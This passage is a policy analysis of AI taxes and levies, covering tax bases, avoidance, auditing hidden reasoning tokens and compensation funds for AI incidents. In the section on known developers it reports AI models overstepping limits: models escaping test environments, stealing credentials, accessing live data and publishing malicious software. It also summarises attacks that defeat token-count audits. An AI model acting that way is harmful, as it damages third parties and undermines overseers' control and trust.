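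For example, a company can check a document with either $3.00 of compute or $3.50 of other resources, and competition keeps its price equal to its cost. A 60-cent tax on the compute raises the cost of the first method to $3.60, so the company switches to the second. Customers pay $3.50 and the government collects nothing. If the government instead taxes the finished document 50 cents, the company keeps using compute, customers still pay $3.50, and the government collects 50 cents. Under the theorem's conditions, for any tax on inputs, some set of taxes on final sales leaves households at least as well off and raises at least as much money.

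Economic Forces' *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* (2026), by the economist Brian Albrecht, argues that taxing compute would raise the cost of drug discovery, fraud detection and weather forecasts, which all use it. Albrecht adds that most compute is capital, and that a tax on capital that can move or shrink tends to fall on workers through lower wages. Compute might deserve a subsidy instead, because companies learn from each other's progress, but Albrecht doubts that anyone can measure these spillovers well enough to set the subsidy.

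Michel (2026) warns in *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas* that taxes on inputs pyramid as goods move through the supply chain. Whether they do depends on how companies set their prices. If a cloud provider adds 30 percent to its costs and a developer adds 50 percent to its own, a $20 chip levy adds $39 to the price the developer's customer pays. If both companies add fixed sums instead, the levy adds $20.

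Not all of the theorem's conditions hold in the AI industry. The theorem assumes that no profit beyond what a firm needs to stay in business goes untaxed, but Nvidia's profits are far above that level and governments tax only part of them. A charge on chips might therefore recover some of the untaxed profit.

### When the charge corrects a harm

The theorem is about raising money, so it doesn't rule out a charge that makes companies pay for harm they do to others. Korinek and Lockwood say their analysis leaves corrective taxes aside, and they list taxing harmful side effects among the standard lessons of public finance. In the document example, suppose the compute does 60 cents of harm to outsiders. Its full cost is then $3.60, so the other method, at $3.50, really is cheaper. A 60-cent tax leads the company to choose that method, which it would not have done without the tax.

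This reply works when harm rises steadily with whatever the government taxes, as it roughly does for a data centre's electricity and the resulting pollution, but it works badly when a few uses do all the harm. Suppose one document check in a hundred does $60 of harm and the rest do none. The average is still 60 cents, so the government sets the same tax. The 99 harmless users switch to the more expensive method and waste 50 cents each, or $49.50 in total. If the harmful user also switches and the harm stops, society avoids $60 of harm at a total cost of $50, so the tax does slightly more good than damage. But a fraudster who expects to make thousands of dollars would pay the 60 cents, and the tax would then waste $49.50 without preventing any harm.

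For misuse and catastrophic risk, a uniform charge on tokens or chips is therefore mostly a way of raising money, and Diamond and Mirrlees's result applies to it. Reason Foundation makes the related point that governments tax cigarettes and carbon because they want less of them, whereas a general cut in AI use would reduce medical research and translation along with the harmful uses.

Raising revenue and reducing harm also require opposite treatment of business customers. Korinek and Lockwood would exempt businesses from a token tax, as would *Position*, because taxing them distorts production. But a business can do as much harm with a model as a household can, so a charge meant to reduce harm should cover both. Exempting businesses would remove much of its effect.

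### What the size of the charge changes

Albrecht points out that the output lost to a tax grows with the square of the rate, which is a strong argument against large taxes and a weak one against small ones. When sellers compete and can supply any amount at the same cost, the loss is:

Loss = ½ × ε_D × t² × S

S is total sales and t is the tax rate. The table assumes annual sales of $100 billion and a demand elasticity of 1. The smallest charge would cover the Federation of American Scientists' highest estimate of the annual cost of an enlarged testing centre. The other two are the revenue rate in Casar's jobs bill and the surcharge Weinberg proposed for displaced workers.

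| Charge | Rate | Money raised | Output lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged testing centre | 0.155 percent | $155 million | $0.1 million |
| Casar's bill | 3 percent | $2.9 billion | $45 million |
| Weinberg's surcharge | 10 percent | $9 billion | $500 million |

The 10 percent surcharge is about 65 times as high as the testing centre's charge and loses more than 4,000 times as much output. Growth in AI use would completely hide the 0.155 percent fall in use caused by the testing centre's charge. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) reports that OpenRouter's traffic rose from 12 billion tokens a week in February 2024 to 164 trillion in October 2026. At that average pace, growth would make up for the fall in about four hours, though OpenRouter has probably grown faster than the whole market.

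The square rule, however, understates the loss from charges on companies with market power. When the price is far above the cost, each lost sale is a large loss even if the tax is tiny. In the chip example, a levy of $20 per chip raises the price by $10, and society loses about 50 cents for each dollar raised. A percentage levy that raised the same money would lose about 13 cents per dollar. For a budget of $100 million a year, the yearly loss would be about $50 million with the fixed levy and $13 million with the percentage levy. American budget guidance from 1992 put the loss from ordinary taxes at 25 cents per dollar, so a fixed levy on chips could be a worse source of money than general taxation, and a percentage levy a better one. A flat sum per developer would cause almost no loss unless it drove a developer out of business.

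Critics also argue that a compute tax would raise too little. Michel cites a forecast of $1.4 trillion in AI spending next year and points out that even a 100 percent tax on it wouldn't cover the federal deficit. But the $155 million for oversight is about a hundredth of one percent of that spending, which suggests that it would be easy to pay for.

The answer changes if safety needs as much money as some economists think. One percent of American GDP, well below the average share in Jones's simulations, is more than $300 billion. Raising that from the AI industry alone would require a levy of more than a fifth of the forecast spending, before companies cut back in response. At that rate, the economists' objections to a compute tax would fully apply.

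## Avoidance, evasion and moving abroad

Companies can lawfully rearrange their business to owe less, which lawyers call avoidance. They can also unlawfully hide what they owe, which is evasion. Under a fee of 50 cents per million tokens, a developer that redesigns its model to use fewer tokens avoids part of the fee. A developer that processes 10 trillion tokens and reports 6 trillion evades $2 million. A government can prosecute evasion, but it can stop avoidance only by changing the law. Some companies will also move the activity to a place or form the charge doesn't cover, which economists call leakage.

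All of these take effort and money, so the size of the charge largely determines how many companies bother.

### Tokens

Each provider defines its own tokens. Irwin and colleagues, in *Position*, aren't very worried about this, because they expect the tax to push providers towards better tokenisers that save energy. That is reasonable if the model really processes fewer tokens, but a provider can bill in a different unit from the one its model processes.

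If a per-token fee applies only to billed tokens, a provider could reduce it by no longer billing for hidden reasoning. Many models generate long reasoning before answering, and providers often bill for it but show the customer only a summary. Suppose an answer takes 1,000 visible tokens and 9,000 hidden ones, at $10 per million. The customer pays 10 cents, and a fee of 50 cents per million tokens comes to half a cent. If the provider bills only for the visible tokens, at $100 per million, the customer still pays 10 cents, but the fee drops to a twentieth of a cent. A fee set as a percentage of the price would stay the same.

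A percentage fee can collect much less when AI is sold by subscription. *AI costs spike as subscriptions hit pricing wall* (Morales, 2026) reports that a $200 ChatGPT subscription can cover up to $14,000 of use at the prices OpenAI charges software developers. A 10 percent fee would therefore collect $20 on the subscription, compared with up to $1,400 if the same use were sold at developer prices. Few subscribers use that much, and the double measure in Casar's bill would cover those who do. AI sold as part of another product is harder to deal with. If a $30 office software package includes an AI assistant, the seller can declare that the assistant accounts for $2 of the price. The tax office would then have to argue about which revenue counts, as India did with its phone companies for 16 years.

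A company makes no sale when it uses its own models. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026 the company's median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at list prices. OpenAI reported in November that the figure had reached $2,400 by October. If 1,000 researchers used that much for 250 days, the total would be $600 million a year, and a 3 percent fee would be $18 million. The law could treat internal use as a sale at list price, as value added tax does with some goods that businesses make for their own use. But a developer's newest models often have no list price because it hasn't released them.

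Levies and fees are hardest to collect when people run open-weight models on their own machines, because no one bills them for the use. Patience (2026) reports in *Patience on AI* that Meta has published an 816-billion-parameter model that runs on two Mac Studio desktop computers. Users lose little capability by switching to such a model, since the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

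### How much use has no meter

Nobody has measured how much AI use escapes every seller's meter, but several figures from 2026 give a partial picture.

Vercel runs a gateway that passes requests from other companies' software to many models. Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026) shows that open-weight models' share of the gateway's tokens rose from 11 percent in April to 29 percent in June. The share was 36 percent in July, according to Vercel, and 56 percent in August, according to Vaughan-Nichols's *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (2026). These models accounted for only 14 percent of spending in August, so a percentage fee on spending would have collected about a seventh of its money from more than half of the tokens.

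All of those tokens went through a meter, however, so the Vercel figures show how much work could move to private machines rather than how much already has. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* points out that customers often pay a hosting company to run open-weight models. One host, Fireworks, says it serves more than 40 trillion tokens a day. Constellation expects businesses to adopt open-weight models faster than they start running them on their own machines, so a government could charge the hosts in the meantime.

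In a survey by the software company Cloudera, 66 percent of respondents said their organisations had moved AI work from public clouds to their own or private systems in the past year, Virtualization Review (2026) reports. Cisco's *The AI Infrastructure Report* (2026) puts the share that have moved work back from the cloud at 60 percent, though it also forecasts a slight shift towards public clouds. Both companies sell products for businesses that run their own systems, and their surveys count the organisations that moved any work without measuring how much they moved. *The ATOM Report* (2026) tracks open models mainly by downloads, which would also be a poor tax base because one downloaded copy might answer no questions or a billion.

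In 2025 OpenAI used about half of its compute for research and training and the rest for answering requests, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). A fee on tokens sold would therefore have missed about half of its computing, and more once free users are left out. Gan's figure for one leading laboratory in 2026 is that at least 73 percent of compute spending goes to uses other than paying customers, which suggests that such a fee would miss a large share.

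### Chips and computing power

Chips are physical objects from a few makers, so companies have less room to redefine them. But people can smuggle them, as they have done to evade American export controls. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. In December 2025 American prosecutors described a ring that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, some relabelled with the name of an invented company.

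Those smugglers supplied buyers who couldn't legally get the chips and would pay extra for them. Evading a $20 levy on a $30,000 chip would save less than the new labels and false paperwork would cost. Evading a 25 percent charge, like the tariff of January 2026, would save $7,500 a chip.

Renting chips abroad is easier than smuggling them and often legal. In 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that four Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with 60 hard drives of training data and rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips there. American rules limited sales of the chips to China but didn't stop Chinese companies from renting time on them elsewhere. A developer could avoid a national chip levy in the same way, if the levy were large enough to make it worthwhile. Renting 100,000 chips at $3 an hour costs about $2.6 billion a year. A levy of $20 per chip, spread over four years, adds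 $500,000 a year to that, and a 10 percent levy adds more than $260 million.

A tax on rented computing would also treat competitors unequally. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power, while Google and Meta own huge numbers of chips. Faivre and Cen warn that large companies would build their own data centres to avoid such a tax. The government could tax internal use as well, but only at a fixed sum per unit, because internal use has no price to take a percentage of.

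The same chips can train a chatbot, rank advertisements or forecast the weather. Epoch AI estimates that most AI computing power probably doesn't go to the leading laboratories. If the charge covered only AI work, companies would relabel what they could as something else. Faivre and Cen suggest that if a company markets an AI product, the government could tax all of its data centre activity. This would discourage exaggerated advertising, but a company could avoid the tax by dropping the word "AI" from its marketing, and the tax would miss a laboratory that sells nothing.

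Efficiency gains reduce some tax bases even when no one is trying to avoid the tax. OpenAI's data centre power rose from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 at the end of 2025, while its computing power grew about 17-fold, according to Epoch AI. A fixed-rate tax on electricity would have raised 9.5 times as much at the end of that period as at the start, but the tax per unit of computing would have fallen by 44 percent.

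A charge on only some kinds of computing would also push work into the other kinds. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted where its staff could run its most capable class of models. OpenAI found that, in the training work it analysed, the computing allocated to those models fell by 59 percent the following week, and other models took up about 85 percent of what was freed. This was a security rule applied to chips OpenAI had already paid for, so the response to a tax might be weaker. But the shift suggests that a levy on the largest models alone would do little to reduce total computing.

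### Developers

A levy on developers needs a definition of "developer". Faivre and Cen ask whether a company that adapts somebody else's model is one. If it is, some companies will avoid the levy by using models off the shelf, skipping adaptations that would have made the models work better.

A developer couldn't avoid New York's assessment by setting up a subsidiary, but it might by using two separately controlled companies. Suppose a laboratory trains a very large model and licenses it for $400 million a year to a sales company, which earns $2 billion from customers. The laboratory's revenue is below the $500 million threshold, and the sales company has trained nothing, so neither meets both the revenue and compute tests unless the state finds that they are one group. A developer could also stop training at 9 × 10²⁵ operations, just short of the compute threshold. A share of a $6 million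 budget is too small to justify reorganising a company, but a levy of $50 million a year might be large enough.

### Checking what companies report

*Position* proposes three stages of enforcement, all of them relying on the cloud company that runs the model.

The cloud company would keep its own count of tokens, and the tax office would compare it with the developer's return. The tax office would catch a developer that reported 6 trillion tokens when the cloud company had counted 10 trillion. Cloud companies already log how much computing each customer uses and whether it is for training or inference, but they would also have to count tokens without exposing customers' conversations. Nobody has shown that they can do this reliably for hidden reasoning. The comparison also fails when one company is both the developer and the cloud, as Google is. Irwin and colleagues would apply the same duties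 to the combined company, which would then be checking its own return.

If a developer's token count can't be trusted, the tax office would use a norm, an official estimate of the average tokens used per request for each type of model. Norway similarly taxes oil companies on an official price instead of the one they report. Suppose the norm is 5,000 tokens and a developer reports 1 billion requests but only 2 trillion tokens. The office would charge it for 5 trillion, so a fee of 50 cents per million tokens would come to $2.5 million instead of $1 million. No established method exists for setting these norms or keeping them current, and some of the data would come from AI companies. The office would also have to know which model answered, since a developer could secretly substitute another. A developer whose model gave short answers might pay too much.

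As a last resort, inspectors can examine the developer's own systems, where a false return would not match the internal logs. Companies will resist this to protect trade secrets.

Researchers have also designed audits that don't need full access. *CoIn* (2025) describes one in which the provider hands over digital fingerprints of its hidden reasoning in blocks, and an outside auditor samples them to check whether they relate to the answer. It caught up to 94.7 percent of inflated counts in its designers' tests. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) instead estimates the number of hidden tokens from the question and answer, so a reported count far from the estimate looks suspicious.

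In *Token Inflation*, Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026) defeat both methods and a third, statistical one. They say all three fail because the provider being audited supplies or influences the evidence. Their attacks inflated token counts, as a dishonest provider would to overcharge customers. A provider evading a token tax would want to understate its counts, and these audits look even weaker against that. An auditor who sees only the blocks a provider submits can't detect the ones it left out, and the statistical test raised an alarm only when counts were too high.

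Hoque and colleagues think the best fix is for a protected part of the processor to count the tokens and sign a receipt, but they haven't built such a system. The tax office would also need proof that no work had bypassed the counter.

When tokens are sold, the tax office can check the invoices that business customers keep, which is simpler than a technical audit. If a provider bills for 10 trillion tokens but reports 6 trillion, the difference will appear in the customers' accounts. Technical audits matter most for use that isn't billed by the token.

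Reports from a few cloud companies could cover a lot of computing. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. For companies that run models on their own machines, Irwin and colleagues suggest an international register of advanced chips. Epoch AI can't identify the owners of a significant minority of AI compute, so the register would be incomplete at first. It would probably never include small setups, such as two desktop computers in an office.

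### What carbon prices did to trade

Governments have worried for decades that a carbon price would move factories abroad. The usual measure is the leakage rate, the rise in emissions elsewhere as a share of the cut at home. If a country cuts 100 tonnes and other countries emit 14 tonnes more as a result, the rate is 14 percent. Frédéric Branger and Philippe Quirion found that average in a 2014 review of 25 studies, mostly simulations.

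Studies of what happened have mostly found less relocation. Helene Naegele and Aleksandar Zaklan looked at European manufacturers' trade and found no evidence that the EU's emissions trading system had shifted production abroad, and Colmer and colleagues found no sign of it among French companies. But the EU gave those industries most of their permits free, and permits were cheap for much of that time. The studies are therefore evidence that small charges cause little relocation, but much weaker evidence about the effect of large ones.

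The EU is replacing free permits with a charge on imports, the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism. Since January 2026 it has applied to steel, cement, aluminium, fertiliser, hydrogen and electricity. The importer pays the EU's carbon price for the emissions from making the goods, minus any carbon price paid abroad. If making a tonne of steel emits 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide and permits cost €73, the full charge is €146. If the producer has paid €20 per tonne of carbon dioxide at home, the charge falls to €106. Importers will pay the full charge only from 2034, when the last free permits for these industries end. In 2026 they pay about 2.5 percent of the full charge if the steel's emissions match the EU's benchmark.

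Two gaps remain. European steelmakers still pay the carbon price on steel they export, and foreign producers can send their cleanest steel to Europe and sell the rest elsewhere.

A border charge on the computing used to produce an AI answer would need trustworthy measurements from foreign data centres, which are harder to get than measurements of a steelworks' emissions. AI services also cross borders in a fraction of a second at almost no cost, so AI companies could have a stronger incentive than steelmakers to move to untaxed countries. Data centres take years to build and can't be moved once they are running, which would slow any move abroad.

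### Charging where the customer is

A government can avoid the problem of distant data centres by taxing the sale instead. Value added tax already works this way, and about 170 countries have one, according to Bloomberg Government. When a French consumer buys a chatbot subscription from an American company, the seller charges French VAT, wherever its computers are. Under EU rules, the seller must determine the customer's country from evidence such as the billing address, the bank's location and the IP address. A foreign seller can register in one EU country and file one return for all of them. The United States has no VAT, but since a 2018 Supreme Court decision its states have been able to make out-of-state sellers collect sales tax.

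VAT would work as a safety charge only if businesses could not reclaim it, because refunds would exempt most business use. At 0.155 percent, the rate that would pay for an enlarged American testing centre, a law firm in Paris that spent $1 million a year on AI would owe $1,550. The firm could try to avoid the charge by buying through a London office, but saving $1,550 would hardly be worth the trouble.

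Digital services taxes are a closer model because they apply to a company's revenue from users in a country. Britain takes 2 percent of what large search engines, social networks and online marketplaces earn from British users. A company can't avoid the tax by moving its servers, though it can dispute how much of its revenue came from Britain. The main threat to these taxes has been political. Canada dropped its digital services tax in June 2025, just before the first payments were due, because President Trump had broken off trade talks over it. A smaller charge on every provider, domestic or foreign, might meet less opposition.

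Charging a fee where the customer is located stops developers from avoiding it by moving abroad, but such a fee doesn't cover training, internal use, or models that developers give away.

### Which bases are hardest to escape

The table ranks the bases for a small charge from hardest to easiest to escape. At a rate of 10 percent or more, charges on chips and electricity would be easier to escape than the table suggests, because moving abroad would become worth the cost.

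| Base | Main ways out | How well it follows the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Large developers, sharing a fixed bill | Staying under a threshold; splitting the company | Poorly; the bill barely changes with conduct |
| Revenue from customers in the country | Bundling AI with other products | Poorly; free use, internal use and published models bring in little or nothing |
| Data centre electricity | Building abroad; unmetered generators | Well for pollution and strain on the grid, poorly for misuse or disasters |
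| Chips | Renting abroad; smuggling at high rates | Poorly, though it covers training and private use |
| Computing used in training | Training abroad; splitting runs; false records | Roughly, for dangers that come from building larger models |
| Tokens, at a fixed sum each | Redefining tokens; bundling; internal use; private machines | Poorly; a fraudster's tokens cost the same as a lawyer's |

The order of the top two is debatable. A developer can't hide that it exists, whereas a company can easily reduce a revenue charge by bundling AI with other products, which is hard to police. But a revenue charge also covers companies that sell AI without training large models.

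The features that make a levy hard to avoid often make it poor at reducing harm. A company can't easily stop being a large developer, so it will pay a flat assessment, but it will pay the same amount whether or not its models are safe. Training compute tracks one kind of danger more closely, but a fee on it is easier to evade because the developer controls both the computing and the records of it. Electricity is the main exception, because the utility's meter is hard to falsify and pollution rises with the amount used.

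## Compensating people harmed in AI incidents

A victim who can identify a responsible party able to pay may not need a compensation fund. For example, EconoFact reports that Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright lawsuit over its training data, which required no tax on the industry. A fund helps when victims can't identify such a party, or when a lawsuit would cost more than it could win.

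### Where lawsuits fall short

A hacker who uses AI to cause harm may leave no trace, or may live in a country that won't enforce a foreign judgment. A start-up with $200 million in assets whose model does $5 billion of damage can pay only four cents on the dollar, even if a court finds it clearly liable. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. If a faulty AI agent costs a million people $40 each, few of them would sue, even though the total harm is $40 million. Class actions can combine small claims, but only when a lawyer can trace the losses to one defendant.

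It is often hard to trace who is responsible for harm caused by AI. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) points out that the model's maker, the cloud provider, the company that customised an agent and the user who gave it a task may all share responsibility. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) describes growing support for shifting part of the burden of proof to developers and deployers, because victims rarely have the evidence. An EU directive that applies from December 2026 will make it easier to claim compensation for harm from defective commercial AI. Rules like these help people who have someone to sue, but not the victims of an unknown hacker or a bankrupt start-up.

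Three American schemes already pay such victims, or stand ready to, in other industries.

### Vaccines: a charge on each dose

In the 1980s, a wave of lawsuits over vaccine injuries drove some manufacturers out of the American market, and the rest raised their prices. Congress responded in 1986 with a no-fault compensation programme (KFF, *Federal Vaccine Injury Compensation Programs*, 2026). The programme is funded by a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents (Rizek, *Overview and Updates of the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program (VICP)*, 2025), so the tax on a dose of the combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine is $2.25.

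An official table lists injuries and when the first symptom must appear. If a case fits, the programme presumes that the vaccine caused the injury unless someone proves another cause. Petitioners with other injuries have to prove the link themselves. The programme pays medical costs and lost wages, plus up to $250,000 for pain and suffering, and $250,000 for a death. People who lose their claim and their appeals may still be able to sue. The law also lets the fund take over a victim's claim against whoever was at fault and keep what it recovers, but most of its income comes from tax and interest.

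The fund held $4.70 billion at the end of November 2025. In the previous fiscal year it collected $131 million in tax and $169 million in interest, and spent $314 million. HRSA, which runs the programme, reports in *Data & Statistics* (2026) that by August 2026 the programme had compensated 13,310 petitions, dismissed a similar number and paid out about $5.6 billion. A decision takes two to three years. Lawyers' fees and costs made up 31 percent of payments in fiscal 2025.

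Presuming that a vaccine caused certain injuries seems to matter a great deal. The separate programme for COVID-19 vaccines has no table of presumed injuries, and by March 2026 it had found only 95 of 6,827 decided claims eligible. The National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program, which has such a table, has compensated about half of its petitions, though it also applies a lower standard of proof. Its generosity makes it less accurate, since about 60 percent of its awards come from settlements in which the government never concluded that the vaccine caused the injury.

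### Oil: a charge on each barrel

The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund drew money from the same kind of per-unit tax. Refineries and importers paid 5 cents on each barrel from 1990, and 9 cents by 2017, but Congress let the tax lapse between 1995 and 2005 and again in 2019. The 9-cent tax lapsed a third time on 31 December 2025, according to the IRS's *Section 4611 Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund Financing Rate Expiration* (2026). Unless Congress revives it, all 18 cents still due on each barrel in 2026 will go to a different fund, for toxic waste sites.

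The oil fund can operate without the tax for now. It held $9.6 billion at the end of fiscal 2024 and earned $362 million in interest that year, more than its recent annual spending, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund Tax* (2025).

Spillers are supposed to pay for their own spills. EPA's *Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund* explains that the fund pays when the spiller is unknown or refuses to pay. The government then pursues the spiller for the money and returns what it recovers to the fund. But the law limits most spillers' liability, and a company that pays more than its limit can claim back the excess.

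The fund can spend up to $1.5 billion on one spill. After the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010, BP and other companies paid about $67 billion directly. If they had been unable to pay, the fund's current limit would have covered about 2 percent of that amount.

The tax also didn't apply to some of the oil that the fund covers, because the tax authority decided in 2011 that crude from oil sands wasn't subject to it. A fund financed by a fee on token sales would have the same gap. People harmed through open-weight models could claim from it, even though the developers who gave those models away had paid nothing into it.

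### Nuclear power: payment after the accident

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 sets up two layers of coverage for nuclear accidents. Each power plant site carries $500 million of private insurance, which costs an average of about $1.5 million a year, according to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. If the damage is greater, the owners of all 95 participating reactors split the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor, or $15 billion altogether. A 5 percent surcharge and the site's own insurance bring the total to about $16.3 billion, and Congress decides what to do about damage beyond that.

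Owners have never had to pay into the second layer. Insurers paid all $71 million in claims and legal costs after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, the worst so far. Victims of a severe release would not have to prove negligence, because operators must waive most of their legal defences.

Victims might have to wait for their money, however. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) notes that owners pay at most $24.7 million per reactor each year. The second layer could therefore supply only $2.3 billion in its first year and would take more than six years to pay in full. Critics also call the liability limit a subsidy. The Fukushima disaster did more than $90 billion of damage to the public, while the limit for a similar American accident at three reactors would be $47.8 billion.

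| | Vaccines | Oil spills | Nuclear accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Vaccine makers, per dose | Refineries and importers, per barrel | Reactor owners, per reactor |
| When | Before the injury | Before the spill | Insurance before, shared bill after |
| What triggers payment | An injury on the table, or proof of cause | A spill whose culprit is unknown or won't pay | Damage to the public from a release |
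| Limit | $250,000 for pain or death; none on the total award | $1.5 billion per spill | About $16.3 billion per accident |
| Does the culprit pay more? | Rarely | Yes, up to its liability limit | Barely; all owners share the excess equally |
| Money available | $4.7 billion | $9.6 billion; tax lapsed | $500 million of insurance per site; the rest on demand |

### Who stays careful

A fund that collects in advance has cash ready, and it collects from companies that may later fail. But someone has to estimate how much it will need, and the money may sit unused for decades. Billing the industry afterwards avoids the estimate but works only if the companies still exist and can pay. That is why GAO's *Nuclear Regulation*, a 2004 report from Congress's audit office, looked at reactors owned by limited liability companies, whose parent companies don't have to cover their debts. Unlike reactor owners,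 who can't move their plants abroad, AI developers could leave the country, and a disaster that triggered the bill might also wipe out much of their business.

How careful companies are depends less on the timing than on whether careless ones pay more. Suppose five equal developers each have a 10 percent chance per year of an accident that does $1 billion of harm. One could halve its risk with safeguards costing $30 million a year, which would prevent an average of $50 million of harm a year. The table shows how much of that $50 million the developer would save.

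| Arrangement | Developer's yearly saving | Are the safeguards worth buying? |
|---|---|---|
| Developer pays for all the harm, in court or to the fund | $50 million | Yes |
| Fund pays, flat levy, no recovery | $0 | No |
| All five split the bill afterwards | $10 million | No |
| Fund recovers, but the developer has only $400 million | $20 million | No |
| Levy falls in line with tested risk | Up to $50 million | Yes, if the tests detect the improvement |

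Recovering compensation from the company responsible for an incident preserves its financial reason to take care, as long as it can pay. A charge that varies with tested safety can also give that reason to companies that couldn't pay. Collecting the money from developers in advance or afterwards doesn't preserve the financial reason by itself, though they have other reasons to take care, such as keeping their customers.

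Under a proposal on Oxford Law Blogs (2025), frontier developers would share any accident costs that the responsible firm couldn't cover, with riskier firms paying more. It suggests estimating risk from inputs such as compute and AI revenue, much as the American bank deposit insurer uses a formula to charge banks. This would raise more money for victims and give each developer a stake in its rivals' safety. But compute and revenue mostly measure size, so the developer in the example would owe the same share of the next bill even after buying its $30 million of safeguards. To reward safeguards, the formula would also need to include test results or an accident record.

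### When the developer is known

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched its own records. Its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes hacking exercises built by its partner Irregular. Both companies wrongly believed the exercises had no internet connection. One Claude model took passwords and other credentials from a real company and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. Another published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, then used stolen credentials to enter a security firm's infrastructure. In September Anthropic reported a fourth incident, which had happened in January.

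The victims here know who is responsible and Anthropic can pay, so money isn't the obstacle to compensating them. By the end of July, Anthropic was working with two of the companies to repair the damage. Hugging Face's chief executive has no plans to sue OpenAI, according to Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*.

A victim who did sue might face a long argument about fault. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) asks whether the main American computer crime law, which also allows civil suits, covers a developer whose AI agent broke in without direct human instruction. Anthropic's own account changed between July, when it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's alignment (its tendency to behave as intended), and September, when it concluded that its models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. A court judging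 negligence would have to weigh the model's training, the faulty set-up and Irregular's part in it. A no-fault fund would need to establish only that a Claude model got in and what the victim lost.

The oil fund's method suits this case. A similar fund would pay the victims quickly, then bill Anthropic, which could agree with Irregular on how to share the cost. A fee on sales would have raised nothing from these test runs, since no customer paid for them.

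But a fund that waits for victims to file claims would have received none. The two companies that Anthropic had managed to contact by 30 July hadn't noticed the intrusions. New York's RAISE Act probably wouldn't have revealed them either. The New York State Senate's text of the act requires developers to report incidents that involve death or injury, catastrophic harm, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk. Anthropic found three of its cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, and the fourth in a set that this scan had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. A developer that expects to be charged for every incident it discloses has less reason to search so thoroughly, so a fund would need a rule requiring developers to report intrusions and a much larger charge for concealing them.

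### When nobody can find the attacker

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects most hacking groups, except the most capable, to focus on using or adapting commercial and open-source models. It also says that releasing capable open-source models probably makes it easier to build similar models and narrower AI tools, for both attack and defence.

The victim of an unidentified attacker has nobody to sue, except perhaps a developer that published its model for free and may be in another country. The oil fund exists for this situation, but the use of AI is harder to prove than an oil spill, because a spill leaves a slick on the water and a stolen database doesn't show whether the thief used AI.

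A fund could follow the vaccine programme and presume that AI caused certain listed kinds of attack. Without this presumption, hardly any victim could prove a claim. But if 100 attacks of a listed kind did $1 million of damage each, and AI made 30 of them possible, the industry would pay $100 million, although only $30 million of the damage depended on AI.

The fund would also give potential victims less reason to take precautions, such as installing updates, because they would expect compensation. To limit this, the fund could pay only companies that met a basic security standard. It could also pay only people whose data was stolen from someone else's computer, since they could not have prevented the theft.

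When there is no attacker to bill, the levy would have to cover nearly all the compensation. The fund would then be only insurance and would not make anyone more careful, so any pressure on developers to think before publishing a model would have to come from something else, such as a release licence.

### How large a fund

Under New York's act, property damage from a single incident is catastrophic if it exceeds $1 billion. A fund that collected $150 million a year would take six years and eight months to reach that amount, or about six years if it earned 4 percent interest.

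Borrowing would pay the victims sooner. If the fund borrowed $1 billion at 5 percent, repaying it from the same levy would take a little over eight years. The fund would have no money for a second incident during that time.

The nuclear method raises much less money in an industry with few members. Eight AI developers paying $158 million each would raise $1.26 billion, compared with $15 billion from 95 reactors. To match the nuclear total of $16.3 billion, each developer would have to promise about $2 billion. Some could raise that easily, but others are still unprofitable and might not be able to raise it at all.

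$150 million a year is a reasonable sum for ordinary claims. With it, the AI fund could pay 3,750 people $40,000 each a year. The vaccine programme paid out $207 million in fiscal 2025, including legal fees.

### Insurance, bonds and immunity

*The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) compares ordinary lawsuits over harm caused by AI agents with two alternatives, legal immunity for companies that adopt safeguards and no-fault compensation. *Bridging Liability Gaps in the Age of AI* (Tran, 2025) proposes a state-backed version of the vaccine programme. It would cover harm that occurs while companies test products under a regulator's supervision and are temporarily exempt from some rules.

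An AI version of the vaccine injury table would be hard to write. A severe allergic reaction minutes after an injection points to the vaccine, but a suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot is harder to attribute. In November 2025 seven families sued AI developers, alleging that chatbots had induced psychosis and encouraged suicide. Faivre and Cen suggest that AI taxes could pay for a database of mental health incidents related to chatbots. That would be a sensible first step, because the table would require such records.

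Private insurance would avoid the need for a public fund, and insurers could charge careless developers more. But insurers are pulling back from AI risks, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, by the Washington think tank CSIS. CSIS compares the situation with that of oil tankers, which need liability cover to dock at nearly all major oil terminals. When Iranian oil cargoes lost their insurance, tankers stopped taking them. If a government made insurance compulsory for AI developers and no insurer would sell it, the rule would amount to a ban.

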